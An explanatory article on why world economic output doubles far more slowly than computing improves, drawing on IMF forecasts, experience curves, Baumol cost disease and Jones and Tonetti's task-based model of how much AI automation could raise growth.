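# Why the economy doubles more slowly than computing improves, and how far AI could close the gap

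## What doubles in twenty years, and what doubles in two

Economists usually measure economic growth, the increase over time in what an economy produces, by real output, also called real gross domestic product (real GDP). This is the value of all the final goods and services an economy produces in a year, adjusted for price changes. "Final" means that bread counts, but the flour in it is not counted again. World real output doubles in roughly twenty years, while the amount of calculation a dollar buys has doubled about every two years.

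At those rates, over forty years output quadruples and calculation becomes about a million times cheaper. Economists have long asked why such a large improvement in computing has not sped up the economy as a whole. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the further question of whether machines that could do nearly all human work would affect output in ways that calculators and office computers never did.

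### Doubling times

A quantity that grows by the same percentage every year doubles at regular intervals. Write the yearly growth rate as a fraction, g, so that 2% is 0.02. The doubling time T is then the number of years for which (1 + g) multiplied by itself T times makes 2, which gives

T = ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

where ln is the natural logarithm and ln 2 is about 0.693. At low rates ln(1 + g) is almost the same as g, so dividing 0.693 by the growth rate is good enough. At 30% the shortcut gives 2.3 years when the right answer is 2.6.

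| Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years |
| 3.5% | 20 years |
| 5% | 14 years |
| 30% | 2.6 years |
| 41% | 2 years |

Writers on AI often use "explosive growth" to mean world output growing at 30% a year or more. At the slow end of the table, small differences in the growth rate matter a good deal. Raising the rate from 3% to 3.5% shortens the doubling time by more than three years.

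### How fast world output grows

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast that world output would grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025, according to Khaleej Times' *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook* (2026). The IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* (2026) had put 2026 growth at 3.0%. Output doubles in about 23 years at 3.1% a year and in about 20 years at 3.5%.

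Other sources put the doubling time anywhere from about 15 years to 25 or a little more. Some of the spread comes from the exchange rates statisticians use to add up countries' output, which affect how much weight each country gets. The IMF's headline figure uses purchasing-power parity, meaning exchange rates at which a given sum would buy the same goods in every country. This gives extra weight to poorer countries, where a dollar goes further, and many of which are growing fast. Market exchange rates give more weight to rich, slow-growing countries. In April, the IMF's *Global Prospects and Policies* (2026) forecast growth for 2026 of 3.1% with purchasing-power weights and 2.6% with market rates. At those rates, the economy would double in 23 and 27 years respectively.

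The doubling time also depends on the period. According to the blog post *Hyperbolic growth*, which relies on long-run estimates by the economist Brad DeLong, world output doubled in the 40 years to 1940, the 20 years to 1960, the 15 years to 1975 and the 20 years to 1995. The doubling since then has taken more than 20 years. So a figure of 15 years describes the post-war boom. David Roodman, in an essay for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put output in 2019 at $74 trillion, double its level 19 years earlier.

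Twenty years is a fair round figure for the doubling time of total real output only, and including inflation or adjusting for population can change it a lot. In the IMF's April tables, world consumer prices rise by 4.1% in 2025. Total output not adjusted for such price rises would grow by more than 7% a year and would seem to double in under ten years. Output per person takes thirty-odd years to double at current rates, because world population is still rising by a little under 1% a year.

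### How fast computing and AI improve

The pace of information technology can be measured in several ways. The best-known measure is the number of transistors, or tiny switches, on a single chip. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, forecast in 1965 that the number of components on a chip would double every year, and in 1975 he lengthened the period to two years. Moore's law, as this became known, describes a physical property of chips that matters to buyers only because it affects speed and cost.

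Calculations per dollar come closer to what the buyer cares about. They measure price-performance, or how much of a technical service one dollar buys. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, take both transistor counts and calculations per dollar to double roughly every two years. They also cite earlier work on the total computing used to train milestone AI models, which doubled every 18 months from 1952 to 2010 and every six months from 2010 to 2022. Total training computing is an input, and it can grow faster than price-performance because developers can spend more money as well as get more for each dollar.

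Software improves separately from hardware. One way to measure its progress is to track how much computing a program needs to reach a fixed result, such as a given score at recognising images. In *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, an 80,000 Hours interview from 2024, the researcher Carl Shulman said that image recognition and language models had in recent years come to match earlier performance with a hundredth of the computation. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do the full range of human mental work.) That is between six and seven halvings, but Shulman did not give exact dates, so the figure can't be converted into a doubling time.

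METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's capability by the length of task it can complete in half of its attempts, where length means the time a skilled person would need. That length has been doubling in a matter of months. This is not a measure of productivity, because a system that can handle tasks twice as long need not be worth twice as much. Its value depends on how many such tasks there are, what people would pay to have them done, and how much checking the results need.

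### Performance and valued output

All of these are measures of price, performance or the amount of an input. Real output is the amount of goods and services produced, weighted by what buyers pay for them, so a thing can get twice as good without the economy producing twice as much. If calculation becomes half as expensive, a firm that uses a computer to work out its payroll saves a little money, but it has no more payroll to calculate than before.

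Shulman gives the example of human computers, people who did arithmetic by hand for a living. Machines now do billions of times as much of that arithmetic, but nobody would value the result at billions of times the old wage bill. Each extra calculation was worth less than the one before because the work that the calculations served did not grow to match. By his rough estimate, each doubling of computing has brought about a fifth of a doubling in the computer industry's revenue, or some 15%. He offered this figure in conversation, without a derivation, so it is best read as an order of magnitude. Computing is also a small part of all spending, which further limits its effect on the growth of the whole economy.

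Economists describe production with a few broad ingredients. Labour is the work that people do. The capital stock is the machines, buildings, vehicles, computers and other produced things that they work with. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the name for whatever lets the same people and the same capital produce more, such as better methods or better organisation. Nobody observes TFP directly. Economists work out how much growth extra labour and capital explain, and TFP is the remainder. A common formula, the Cobb–Douglas production function, ties the three together:

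Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

Here Y is output, K capital, L labour and A productivity. The number α is the percentage by which output rises when capital rises by 1%.

Douglas and Verstyuk applied this formula to AI research itself, measuring capital in calculations per second. From the share of revenue spent on pay, they estimated α at about 0.45 for the United States economy and about 0.20 for research and development organisations. The second figure is unrelated to Shulman's fifth, which concerns revenue. With α at 0.20, doubling computing multiplies research output by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, if nothing else changes, so output doubles after five doublings of computing. If computing doubles every two years, research output should therefore double every ten, and they found that AI papers and patents did double about every ten years over the long run. Scores on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests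 of performance, doubled every 2.5 to 3 years, perhaps because AI's share of all computing was growing. A count of papers is a crude measure of valued output. Still, even in AI research, the field closest to the computers, output grew more slowly than computing.

If anything, the Cobb–Douglas formula overstates how much computing adds to output, because it assumes that enough of one input can always make up for a shortage of another. Many inputs are complements, meaning that more of one is worth little without more of the other, as with bricks and bricklayers. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is exactly one in the Cobb–Douglas formula. When it is below one, the inputs are complements, and adding more of one while the other stays fixed brings output closer and closer to a ceiling. At zero, the inputs work only in fixed proportions,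 and the scarcer one alone determines output.

Much therefore depends on whether machines only assist people or can replace them. Full automation means that machines can do every physical and mental task that production needs. Until then, the number of people limits growth. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* points out that doubling times much shorter than 10 to 20 years would require radical changes in fertility, unless machine intelligence can substitute for human labour. Shulman argues that doubling a country's population roughly doubles its output or better once the capital stock has caught up, because the extra people add to every kind of work at once; computers so far have added to only a few kinds.

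### Two early extrapolations

The best-known attempt to predict economic growth from the progress of computing is *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He plotted the speed per dollar of 49 twentieth-century calculating machines, and found that it doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He called this "double exponential" growth and expected it in the economy as well. American labour productivity had grown by 1.6% a year until 1994 and by 2.4% a year after that, reaching 5.3% in one quarter of 2000. Kurzweil took these figures for the start of the steep part of the curve, and thought the American economy could safely grow much faster than the 3.5% a year that policy-makers then considered the limit.

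The acceleration in growth that Kurzweil forecast did not come. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, found that between 2002 and 2024 American growth passed 3.5% only in 2004, during the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Kurzweil conceded in a 2024 book that measured productivity growth had slowed, and blamed this largely on free digital products that GDP leaves out. Even if that explanation is right, his 2001 essay never worked out how much output each fall in the price of computing should add. It gave examples of savings, such as an oil company that cut the cost of finding a barrel from nearly $10 to under $1.

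Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started instead from estimates of world output going back two million years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised through 2000), he fitted them with a few eras, or "modes", each with its own steady growth rate. His preferred version has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Largest part of the economy from |
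|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 |

Each mode grew more than a hundred times faster than the one before. Hanson calculated that if another transition brought a jump of similar size, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, and that the change could arrive within a century. He was cautious about this estimate. He wrote in the abstract of his December 2000 version that the record only "weakly suggests" such a mode, and in his later post *Testing My Growth Model* he described an economy that doubles every month or faster.

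There are good reasons not to rely on Hanson's forecast. It is based on only a handful of transitions, and the answer changes with the formula. When Hanson simply added the modes together, the next doubling time could be anywhere from about 18 days to four years. A commenter in the online discussion *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that almost nobody in this literature, Hanson included, had systematically tested how well the curves fit. The preferred model also fits recent growth poorly. In its formula, growth when industry overtakes farming is the average of the two modes' rates, or about 5.5% a year around 2020. The IMF's figure for 2026 is 3.1%.

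Hanson's remark about how such transitions happen has held up better than his dates. He observed that parts of an economy often grow much faster than the whole, but almost always slow down as the size of the whole economy begins to limit them. Very rarely, a fast-growing process changes the economy so deeply that total output starts to grow at the new pace. Computing has so far grown quickly without bringing total output up to its pace.

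Disagreement about AI and growth is largely about whether AI would be one of the rare cases. Some economists expect that the tasks left to people will keep growth slow, however good machines become at everything else. Others think that once machines can do all the work, automated factories will build more automated factories, and industry could double in about a year. In Shulman's faster version, described in the introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview, a machine economy might copy all its components every few months. Still others think output statistics are the wrong thing to watch, because AI could transform what people and states can do without a matching rise in measured GDP.

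## Why computing improves fast while total output grows slowly

Computing improved faster than almost any other technology, but it has changed economic growth little because it remained a small part of what the economy produces. Its share stayed small largely because its prices fell so fast. People who disagree about how AI will affect growth mostly agree on this explanation.

### Smaller parts

A computer chip is a piece of silicon carrying a very large number of nearly identical switches, called transistors. Each switch represents information by being on or off, and its size makes no difference to the user. Engineers could therefore keep shrinking the switches without making the chip less useful, which they could not do with a car or a loaf of bread.

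Shrinking transistors also improves several things at once. Suppose engineers cut the length and width of every transistor by 30%. Each transistor takes up about half the area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the same piece of silicon. The cost of processing the silicon rises by much less than that, so each transistor gets cheaper. Signals travel shorter distances, and the transistors can switch about 1.4 times as fast. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his team at IBM described how to shrink transistors without producing more heat, by lowering the voltage in the same proportion as the dimensions. Each transistor then uses about half the power, so the chip as a whole uses no more than before. The same area of silicon can therefore do about 2.8 times as many switching operations a second (2 × 1.4) on the same power.

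Few other products can improve the way chips do. At a doubling every two years, chips improve 64-fold in twelve years. The same improvement in fuel economy would take a car from 40 miles per gallon to 2,560. Nobody knows how to build such a car, because it would still have to push people and steel through the air.

Some of these gains ended in the 2000s. Clock speed, the rate at which a processor steps through its work, rose from about 5 million steps a second in IBM's 1981 personal computer to about 2 billion in 2000, then levelled off near 3.5 billion. Very small transistors leak current and give off more heat than Dennard's rule predicts, so faster clocks would have made chips too hot. Manufacturers kept adding transistors, but used them to put several processors on one chip. Two processors finish a job in half the time only if a programmer can divide the job in two.

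### Rising research effort

Shrinking transistors took more and more research. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured this increase by adding up each year's research spending from 1971 to 2014 at 30 semiconductor firms and 11 makers of semiconductor equipment. They used patents to estimate how much of each firm's research concerned chips. They then divided each year's total by the pay of highly educated workers to get the number of researchers it could have hired.

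Keeping the number of transistors on a chip doubling every two years took 18 times as much research effort at the end of those 43 years as at the beginning. Estimates of the increase for the whole industry range from eightfold, on the narrowest count of research spending, to 26-fold, on the broadest. Bloom and colleagues kept the 18-fold figure in the version that the *American Economic Review* published in 2020.

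To compare chips with other fields, they used a formula common in growth theory:

growth rate of A = c × S / A^β

Here A is the level of the technology, S is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent β describes how quickly progress gets harder. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep A growing at the same rate. If β is one, each doubling of A halves what a researcher adds to the growth rate, so research effort must double to keep the growth rate the same. When A grows at a steady rate, β equals the growth rate of research effort divided by the growth rate of A.

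For chips, research effort grew by about 7% a year and transistor density by 35%, so β is about 0.2. (The 35% is a continuously compounded rate, equivalent to 41% annual growth, or a doubling every two years.) Each doubling of density therefore required about 15% more research effort (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15).

Progress was much harder to sustain across the whole American economy. Bloom and colleagues compared the growth of total factor productivity (TFP) since the 1930s with investment in research, software and other intellectual property. Research effort rose 23-fold, yet productivity did not grow any faster. They put β at 3.4, which means each doubling of TFP required more than ten times the research effort. Most of their estimates of β for crop yields lie between 2.5 and 7, and those for American listed companies between about 1 and 2.

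The productivity of chip research fell by 6.8% a year, faster than the 5.3% for the whole economy, even though chips have a low β. Bloom and colleagues explain this by how fast chip research expanded. More researchers use up the easier ideas sooner. The extra research was still worth paying for, even as each researcher achieved less, because demand for better chips came from so many industries.

These comparisons depend on what A measures. Transistor density is a physical count, while TFP is based on the value of output. If the value of a chip had grown only a fifth as fast as its density, chips would have a β of about 1 for the same research spending, close to the figures for listed companies. So the low β is good evidence that engineers found it relatively easy to keep shrinking transistors, but weaker evidence that research on chips was unusually good at producing value.

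### Experience curves

Producers also learn by producing. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright observed that the cost of building an aeroplane fell by about the same percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Economists call this pattern an experience curve, or Wright's law, and write it as

cost = B × X^(−w)

where X is cumulative output, meaning everything made so far, and B and w are constants for the product. The cost halves after 1/w doublings of X. If w is 0.5, for example, cumulative output must double twice, to four times its starting level, before the cost falls by half.

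The pattern includes gains from better processes, changes in the market and new generations of a product, as well as from practice on the factory floor. Space launch is a recent example. *From Sputnik to Starship* reports that launch costs per kilogram fell by 0.34% for each 1% rise in the total payload sent to space, so they halved with about every three doublings of that total.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared Wright's law with five other formulas, including a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage every year regardless of how much is produced. They collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, including chemicals, computer parts, energy equipment and beer, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They fitted each formula to the data up to some past year, used it to forecast the following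 years, and checked the forecasts against what had happened.

Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was nearly as accurate. A typical forecast ten years ahead was wrong by a factor of about one and a half. The two laws performed similarly because the output of most of these products also grew at a steady rate. If output doubles every three years and cost halves every six, cost halves with every second doubling of output, and both formulas fit. Such data can't show whether producing more of something makes it cheaper, or whether it gets cheaper for other reasons and people then buy more of it.

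A sudden jump in production would help to distinguish Wright's law from Moore's law. Nagy and colleagues pointed out that if solar panel output began to grow faster, Wright's law would predict a faster fall in costs and Moore's law would not. Their database had too few such cases to test this. Which law is right matters for forecasts about robots, whose output might grow much faster than that of earlier machines.

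Computing's cost curves seem to have much the same shape as those of other technologies. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated Wright's law for 51 products, using mostly the same database. The table converts some of its estimates into doubling and halving times.

| Product | Doublings of cumulative output needed to halve the cost | Years for cumulative output to double | Years for the cost to halve |
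|---|---|---|---|
| Hard disks | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Transistors | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Memory chips | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Phenol | 1.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Ethylene | 1.9 | 6.1 | 12 |
| Solar panels | 2.6 | 2.2 | 5.7 |
| Primary aluminium | 4.9 | 7.5 | 32 |

The cost of transistors halved with about every 1.2 doublings of cumulative output, as did the cost of phenol, a chemical used to make plastics. But cumulative output doubled every 14 months for transistors and every eight years for phenol. On these figures, computing got cheaper quickly mainly because its output grew quickly, not because chip makers learned more from each doubling.

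Miniaturisation helps explain how output could grow at that pace. A chip maker can produce twice as many transistors from the same area of silicon by making them smaller, while a chemical firm needs about twice as much raw material to make twice as much phenol, and has to find buyers for the extra phenol. Cheaper transistors led to new products that used more of them, so falling costs raised output, which in turn lowered costs.

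There are some problems with the data. They cover only products for which researchers happened to find figures, and many of the chemicals come from a 1972 study by the Boston Consulting Group. Transistors today are also very different from those made in 1970. For products whose output grows slowly, the estimates depend heavily on how much was made before the records began. Lafond and colleagues note that this is why milk has such a large exponent. Taken literally, that exponent means the cost of milk would halve with less than half a doubling of cumulative output.

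These figures are easy to confuse with the ones for research effort. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note on automated factories, tabulates how many times production must double to halve costs in various sectors. It lists 0.2 for Moore's law, 3 for the whole economy and between 1 and 10 for most industries, but the first two figures come from Bloom and colleagues, who measured research effort instead of production.

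Rearranging the formula for research shows that A^β grows in proportion to all the research done so far, so the technology doubles each time cumulative research has doubled β times. For chips, each doubling of density took 0.2 doublings of cumulative research. The comparable figure for production, given in the table above, is 1.2 doublings. The two figures are consistent because cumulative transistor output grew more than eight times as fast as research effort on transistors.

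Chips look much less exceptional when measured by production. They need about as many doublings of production as phenol and a little under half as many as solar panels. The figure of 3 for the whole economy does not mean that goods in general become half as expensive each time total production doubles three times.

### Why computing stayed a small share of the economy

To see how much a fast-growing industry adds to total growth, multiply its share of output by its growth rate. An industry that makes up 3.5% of output and grows by 20% a year adds

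0.035 × 20% = 0.7 percentage points

to the growth of the economy. If everything else grows by 2.5%, total output grows by 3.1%. One industry is growing eight times as fast as the rest, and the economy as a whole grows only 0.6 points faster than it would if that industry were no different from the others.

At constant prices, the fast industry would pass half of total output after about 21 years, and by then the whole economy would be growing by more than 11% a year. Computing has been growing quickly for much longer than that, but it has never come close to half of output, because its prices fell.

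An industry's share of the economy depends on how much buyers spend on its output, which is price multiplied by quantity. If people buy 20% more computing and its price falls by 12%, spending rises by 5.6%, since 1.20 × 0.88 = 1.056. If total spending in the economy also rises by 5.6%, the industry's share stays the same. Statisticians in the United States regularly update the prices they use to calculate real output, so additional computing is valued at roughly its current price rather than its 1970 price.

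In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones put information technology at roughly 3% to 4.5% of American value added between 1985 and 2025. (Value added is what an industry sells minus what it buys from other industries.) Computers spread to almost every workplace over those forty years, but the share stayed small because, as Jones wrote, "rapid price declines dominate". An industry of that size growing 20% a year would add between 0.6 and 0.9 percentage points to total growth.

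At the same time, spending tends to move towards industries where productivity grows slowly. William Baumol described this effect in the 1960s, and economists call it cost disease or the Baumol effect. Performing a string quartet takes as many musicians and as much time as it did when the piece was written. But the musicians could take other jobs, so their pay has to rise along with pay elsewhere, and concerts become more expensive compared with manufactured goods.

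A simple example shows how this affects growth. Suppose an economy has a fixed number of workers, all earning the same wage, in two industries of equal size. Output per worker doubles every ten years in one industry and never changes in the other. Buyers always want the two products in equal amounts.

| Year | Output per worker in the fast industry | Slow industry's share of workers and spending | Total output | Growth over the decade |
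|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 100 | |
| 10 | 2 | 67% | 133 | 33% |
| 20 | 4 | 80% | 160 | 20% |
| 30 | 8 | 89% | 178 | 11% |
| 40 | 16 | 94% | 188 | 6% |

The fast industry keeps improving at the same rate, but growth slows because fewer and fewer people work there. Each time its workers become more productive, some of them have to move to the slow industry to keep the two products in balance. Total output stays below 200 however productive the fast industry becomes.

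This is an extreme case, because the buyers never replace one product with the other. In practice, how spending shifts depends on the elasticity of substitution. If it is below one, the share of the industry with falling prices shrinks, as in the example. If it is above one, buyers switch to the cheaper product so readily that its share grows. The small share of information technology suggests that buyers did not switch to computing on nearly the scale needed for it to make up most of the economy. This evidence is only indirect, though, because new uses for computers and rising incomes also affect the share.

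### The productivity rise of 1995 to 2004

For about nine years, computing seemed to speed up the American economy. In the figures Ray Kurzweil used in 2001, yearly growth in output per hour of work rose by 0.8 percentage points after 1994. Many studies traced the acceleration to advances in making semiconductors, which sharply cut the prices of chips and the products that contain them.

Cheaper chips can raise productivity in two main ways. The industry that makes computers produces more with the same people and equipment, which raises its TFP. Other firms then buy more computers, so each of their workers has more capital to work with. Economists measure these effects separately with growth accounting, which divides growth among its causes. The first effect equals the computer industry's share of output multiplied by its TFP growth. The second equals the share of income that goes to the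 owners of computers multiplied by the growth of computing equipment per worker.

Both shares are small, so only a very large change in computing would noticeably change total output. For example, an industry with 4% of output would have to grow roughly 20 percentage points a year faster than before to add 0.8 points to the economy's growth, the same as the rise in Kurzweil's figures. More computers per worker in other industries would account for some of that rise, so the computer industry would not have to speed up that much.

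The same arithmetic helps explain why such a rise can end even while computers keep improving. If the industry's growth goes from 20% to 40% a year, the economy grows 0.8 percentage points faster, but only until the industry's growth returns to 20%. Some of the gains from using computers may also have come only once. A retailer that reorganises its warehouses around computers becomes more productive, but it can't repeat that change every year.

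The faster growth ended around 2004. Bloom and colleagues cite the economist Robert Gordon, who considers 1996 to 2004 a temporary blip and expects productivity growth to return, at best, to the slower rates of 1973 to 1996. They also mention the view that the global financial crisis temporarily held growth down. The crisis may well explain part of the weak growth that followed it, but it began several years after the faster growth ended.

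Computers may still have done more for growth than these figures suggest, because nobody knows how fast the economy would have grown without them. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), which summarises a journal article by Jones, points out that American income per person has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1870. Electric power, the internal combustion engine and the computer all arrived during that time without changing the long-run rate.

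Jones suggests that inventions like these may be what kept growth from slowing down. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep growth steady, so growth could well have fallen without major new technologies. The idea is hard to test. If it is right, AI might only keep growth at 2% for a while longer, which Jones calls a pessimistic but possible view.

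### Computers did few of the economy's tasks

Carl Shulman's rule of thumb, that each doubling of computing brought about a fifth of a doubling in the industry's revenue, fits this account fairly well. With twice as much computing sold and revenue only 15% higher, the average price must have fallen by about 43%. If the amount of computing doubled every two years, revenue would grow by about 7% a year. World output has lately grown at about that rate before correction for inflation, so computing's share of the economy would hardly change. This is only a rough check on a rough figure. (It is a coincidence that β for chips is also 0.2. That number concerns research effort, and this one revenue.)

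In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said the figure was low because computers could do only a small portion of the economy's tasks. Machines took over the arithmetic that human computers had done, but little of the surrounding work.

He also argued that the total amount of computing was small until recently compared with human brains. By his estimate, an H100, an Nvidia AI chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, can do about as much computation as one brain. Adding ten million of them a year to a world of 8 billion people would increase the total computation by only about 0.1%. Earlier computers were closer to ant brains in computing power, so doubling their number would not be expected to double the economy.

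The comparison with brains is less convincing than the point about tasks. Nobody knows precisely how much computation a brain does, and a chip as powerful as a brain is of little use for most human work without software that can do it. Old computers were also worth far more than the comparison suggests, because a machine with very little computing power could do a large firm's accounts.

Jones gives a similar explanation to Shulman's. He writes that people today have 100 million times as many transistors on a desktop computer as in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times more productive. A computer can carry out a large calculation almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which calculation to do and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such necessary steps weak links when they hold back everything that depends on them.

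Economic growth may depend more on how much work machines do than on how fast they improve. Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that, within individual tasks, the productivity of capital in the United States has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. They describe their numbers as preliminary. If the estimates are right, automation raises growth mainly by moving tasks from people to machines, whose productivity grows faster.

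Shulman expects his one-fifth figure to rise as AI learns to do more kinds of work, and to reach one or more if machines can replace people broadly. If the figure were one, doubling the amount of computing would double the industry's revenue. Jones also thinks growth could accelerate, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, which would delay most of the gains.

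## The view that tasks left to people will keep growth slow

Jones expects AI to change the world much more between 2015 and 2045 than the internet did between 1990 and 2020. He takes seriously the possibility that machines will one day do every task a person can do, and that growth will then explode. But he expects this to take decades, because of the weak links in production.

Jones argues that almost anything of value takes many steps to produce, and doing more of one step rarely makes up for a failure at another. Selling a phone takes design, manufacturing, marketing and shops. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer built a theory of economic development on this idea and named it after the O-rings of the space shuttle Challenger. These rubber seals became brittle in record cold and leaked, and the shuttle exploded, as Conversable Economist recounts. Better engines would not have saved it.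 Jones says that making 17 links in a chain of 20 infinitely strong may likewise do little to strengthen the chain.

He also points out that electricity and computers each took about fifty years to change the economy. Driverless cars finished a desert race organised by DARPA, an American defence research agency, in 2005, but more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving.

Jones and Tonetti turned this argument into a model and quantified it with American data. They have revised their numbers several times. Unless otherwise stated, the numbers below come from Version 0.4 of their paper, dated 29 March 2026.

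### How the model works

The model has a fixed list of tasks, all of them necessary. Farming, for example, has always required tilling the soil. Farmers once did it by hand, then with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. Jones and Tonetti treat inventions like these as better ways of doing an old task, so the list never gets longer.

Output depends on how much of each task gets done:

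Y = (a₁Y₁^ρ + a₂Y₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here Y is total output, Y₁ is the amount of the first task, a₁ is its weight, and so on for every task. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. When σ is below one, ρ is negative, so a task that machines do in enormous quantities adds almost nothing to the sum in the brackets. A scarce task adds a lot to the sum, which holds output down.

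The formula is easiest to understand when σ is 0.5, which makes ρ equal to −1. It then works like the average speed of a journey, where the times for each stage add up. If one stage takes 2% of the total time, making it instantaneous shortens the journey by only 2%.

Either people or machines can do each task:

Y₁ = k₁K₁ + l₁L₁

K₁ and L₁ are the capital and labour used for the task, and k₁ and l₁ are how much of the task one unit of each can do. A machine can fully replace a worker within a task, and firms use whichever is cheaper for each task. One kind of work can't easily replace another.

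Suppose a worker costs $30 an hour and packs 60 boxes an hour, so each box costs 50 cents to pack. A machine rents for $20 an hour but packs only 20 boxes, or $1 a box. Once engineers improve it to 40 boxes an hour, it costs the same per box as the worker, so the firm might as well switch, though it saves nothing at first. But if the machine keeps improving by 4% a year, the cost of packing a box halves in about 18 years, while a worker without a machine would still be packing 60 an hour.

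In the model, automation raises growth through these later improvements, while the people who used to pack boxes move to the remaining tasks, where labour is scarce. If firms stopped automating more tasks, those already automated would keep getting cheaper and make up a shrinking share of total costs, which is the cost disease again. Further improvements in the machines would then add little to total output.

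### What unlimited software would add

Jones and Tonetti use the model to ask what would happen if software became infinitely productive. In a competitive market, a task's share of all costs is equal to its share of the sum in the brackets above. Call this share s. If machines can do an unlimited amount of the task, its term falls to zero and the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its old size. Raising this to the power 1/ρ, which is σ/(σ − 1), gives the change in output:

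new output / old output = (1 − s)^(σ/(σ − 1))

Software makes up about 2% of American output. If σ is 0.5, the power is −1 and output is multiplied by 1/0.98, a gain of about 2%. For a small share s, the gain is roughly s × σ/(1 − σ).

They make the same calculation for all cognitive work, meaning everything a person could do remotely with a computer. About two-thirds of output goes to labour, and they assume half of this pays for cognitive work, so s is one-third. The table shows the factor by which total output would increase in each case.

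| Elasticity σ | Unlimited software (s = 2%) | Unlimited cognitive work (s = 33%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.005 | 1.11 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 |
| 0.8 | 1.08 | 5.1 |
| 1 | no limit | no limit |

Jones and Tonetti prefer an elasticity of 0.3. At that value, unlimited software would raise output by less than 1%, and unlimited cognitive work would raise it by 19%. Conversable Economist also reports the 19% figure but describes cognitive work as half of all inputs. It is actually half of labour's share.

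At an elasticity of 0.8, the gain from software would be about 8%, nearly ten times the gain at 0.3, and unlimited cognitive work would make output five times as large. At an elasticity of one, no task is essential, and unlimited amounts of any one task would make output infinite. So software's small share of the economy implies that AI can add little to growth only if tasks are also poor substitutes for each other, and nobody can observe the elasticity between tasks directly.

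Jones and Tonetti support their choice of 0.3 with studies of how easily capital replaces labour. They cite a 2022 review by Gechert and colleagues, which found an average of 0.3 across many such studies, and two more recent papers with estimates of 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.7. They argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower than these figures, because the studies also count it as substitution when firms replace labour by giving machines new tasks.

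They also look at the share of American business income that computers earn. It rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the internet boom of the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%, even though computing power kept growing enormously. The decline supports an elasticity below one, but it does not show whether the right figure is 0.3 or 0.8.

The formula also leaves out what the people and machines freed by automation would do next, because Jones and Tonetti hold the amount of every other task fixed. If the people and equipment now used for software moved to other work and were equally good at it, the gain at an elasticity of 0.5 would be about 4% instead of 2%. The difference is larger for cognitive work: with σ at 0.3, output would rise by nearly 50% instead of 19% if all the office workers moved to physical work and did it as well as the people already there. Many of them could not do so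 quickly, so 19% is closer to the immediate effect, and the longer-run gain should be higher.

### How much automation has mattered so far

To measure the effect of past automation, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over and when. No statistical office collects this information, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that looks for sources and writes up what it finds. For each industry, they asked it to list 100 or more essential tasks that people could do in principle and that already existed in 1950. They then asked what fraction of each task machines were doing at intervals of about ten years, and averaged the fractions over all the tasks.

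By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. Each year they took over about 1.7% of the tasks that people were still doing.

The next step was to separate the improvement of machines from the improvement of people. Official statistics imply that labour became more productive by 2.3% a year, in the sense that output grew as if each worker counted for 2.3% more. But some of this happened because the same people were concentrating on fewer tasks. In the model, this effect equals the automation rate divided by 1 − σ:

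1.7% / 0.7 ≈ 2.4%

This accounts for all of the 2.3% and slightly more. By this estimate, people barely got better at any given task, and other sources of productivity, such as better products, added almost nothing on balance. The official figures already exclude the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti suspect that a college graduate today, without a computer, would not be much better at writing essays or doing matrix algebra than a graduate in 1950.

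Machines must therefore explain nearly all of TFP growth, which averaged 1.2% a year from 1950 to 2023. The tasks that machines did accounted for about 35% of costs on average, so machines must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people:

−0.1% + 0.35 × 3.6% ≈ 1.2%

This calculation also assumes that firms tend to automate tasks with higher labour costs than the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that machines often do well at things people find hard, such as chess, and badly at things people find easy, such as walking. If so, people will be relatively unproductive at the tasks that machines take over next, and those tasks will use a lot of labour.

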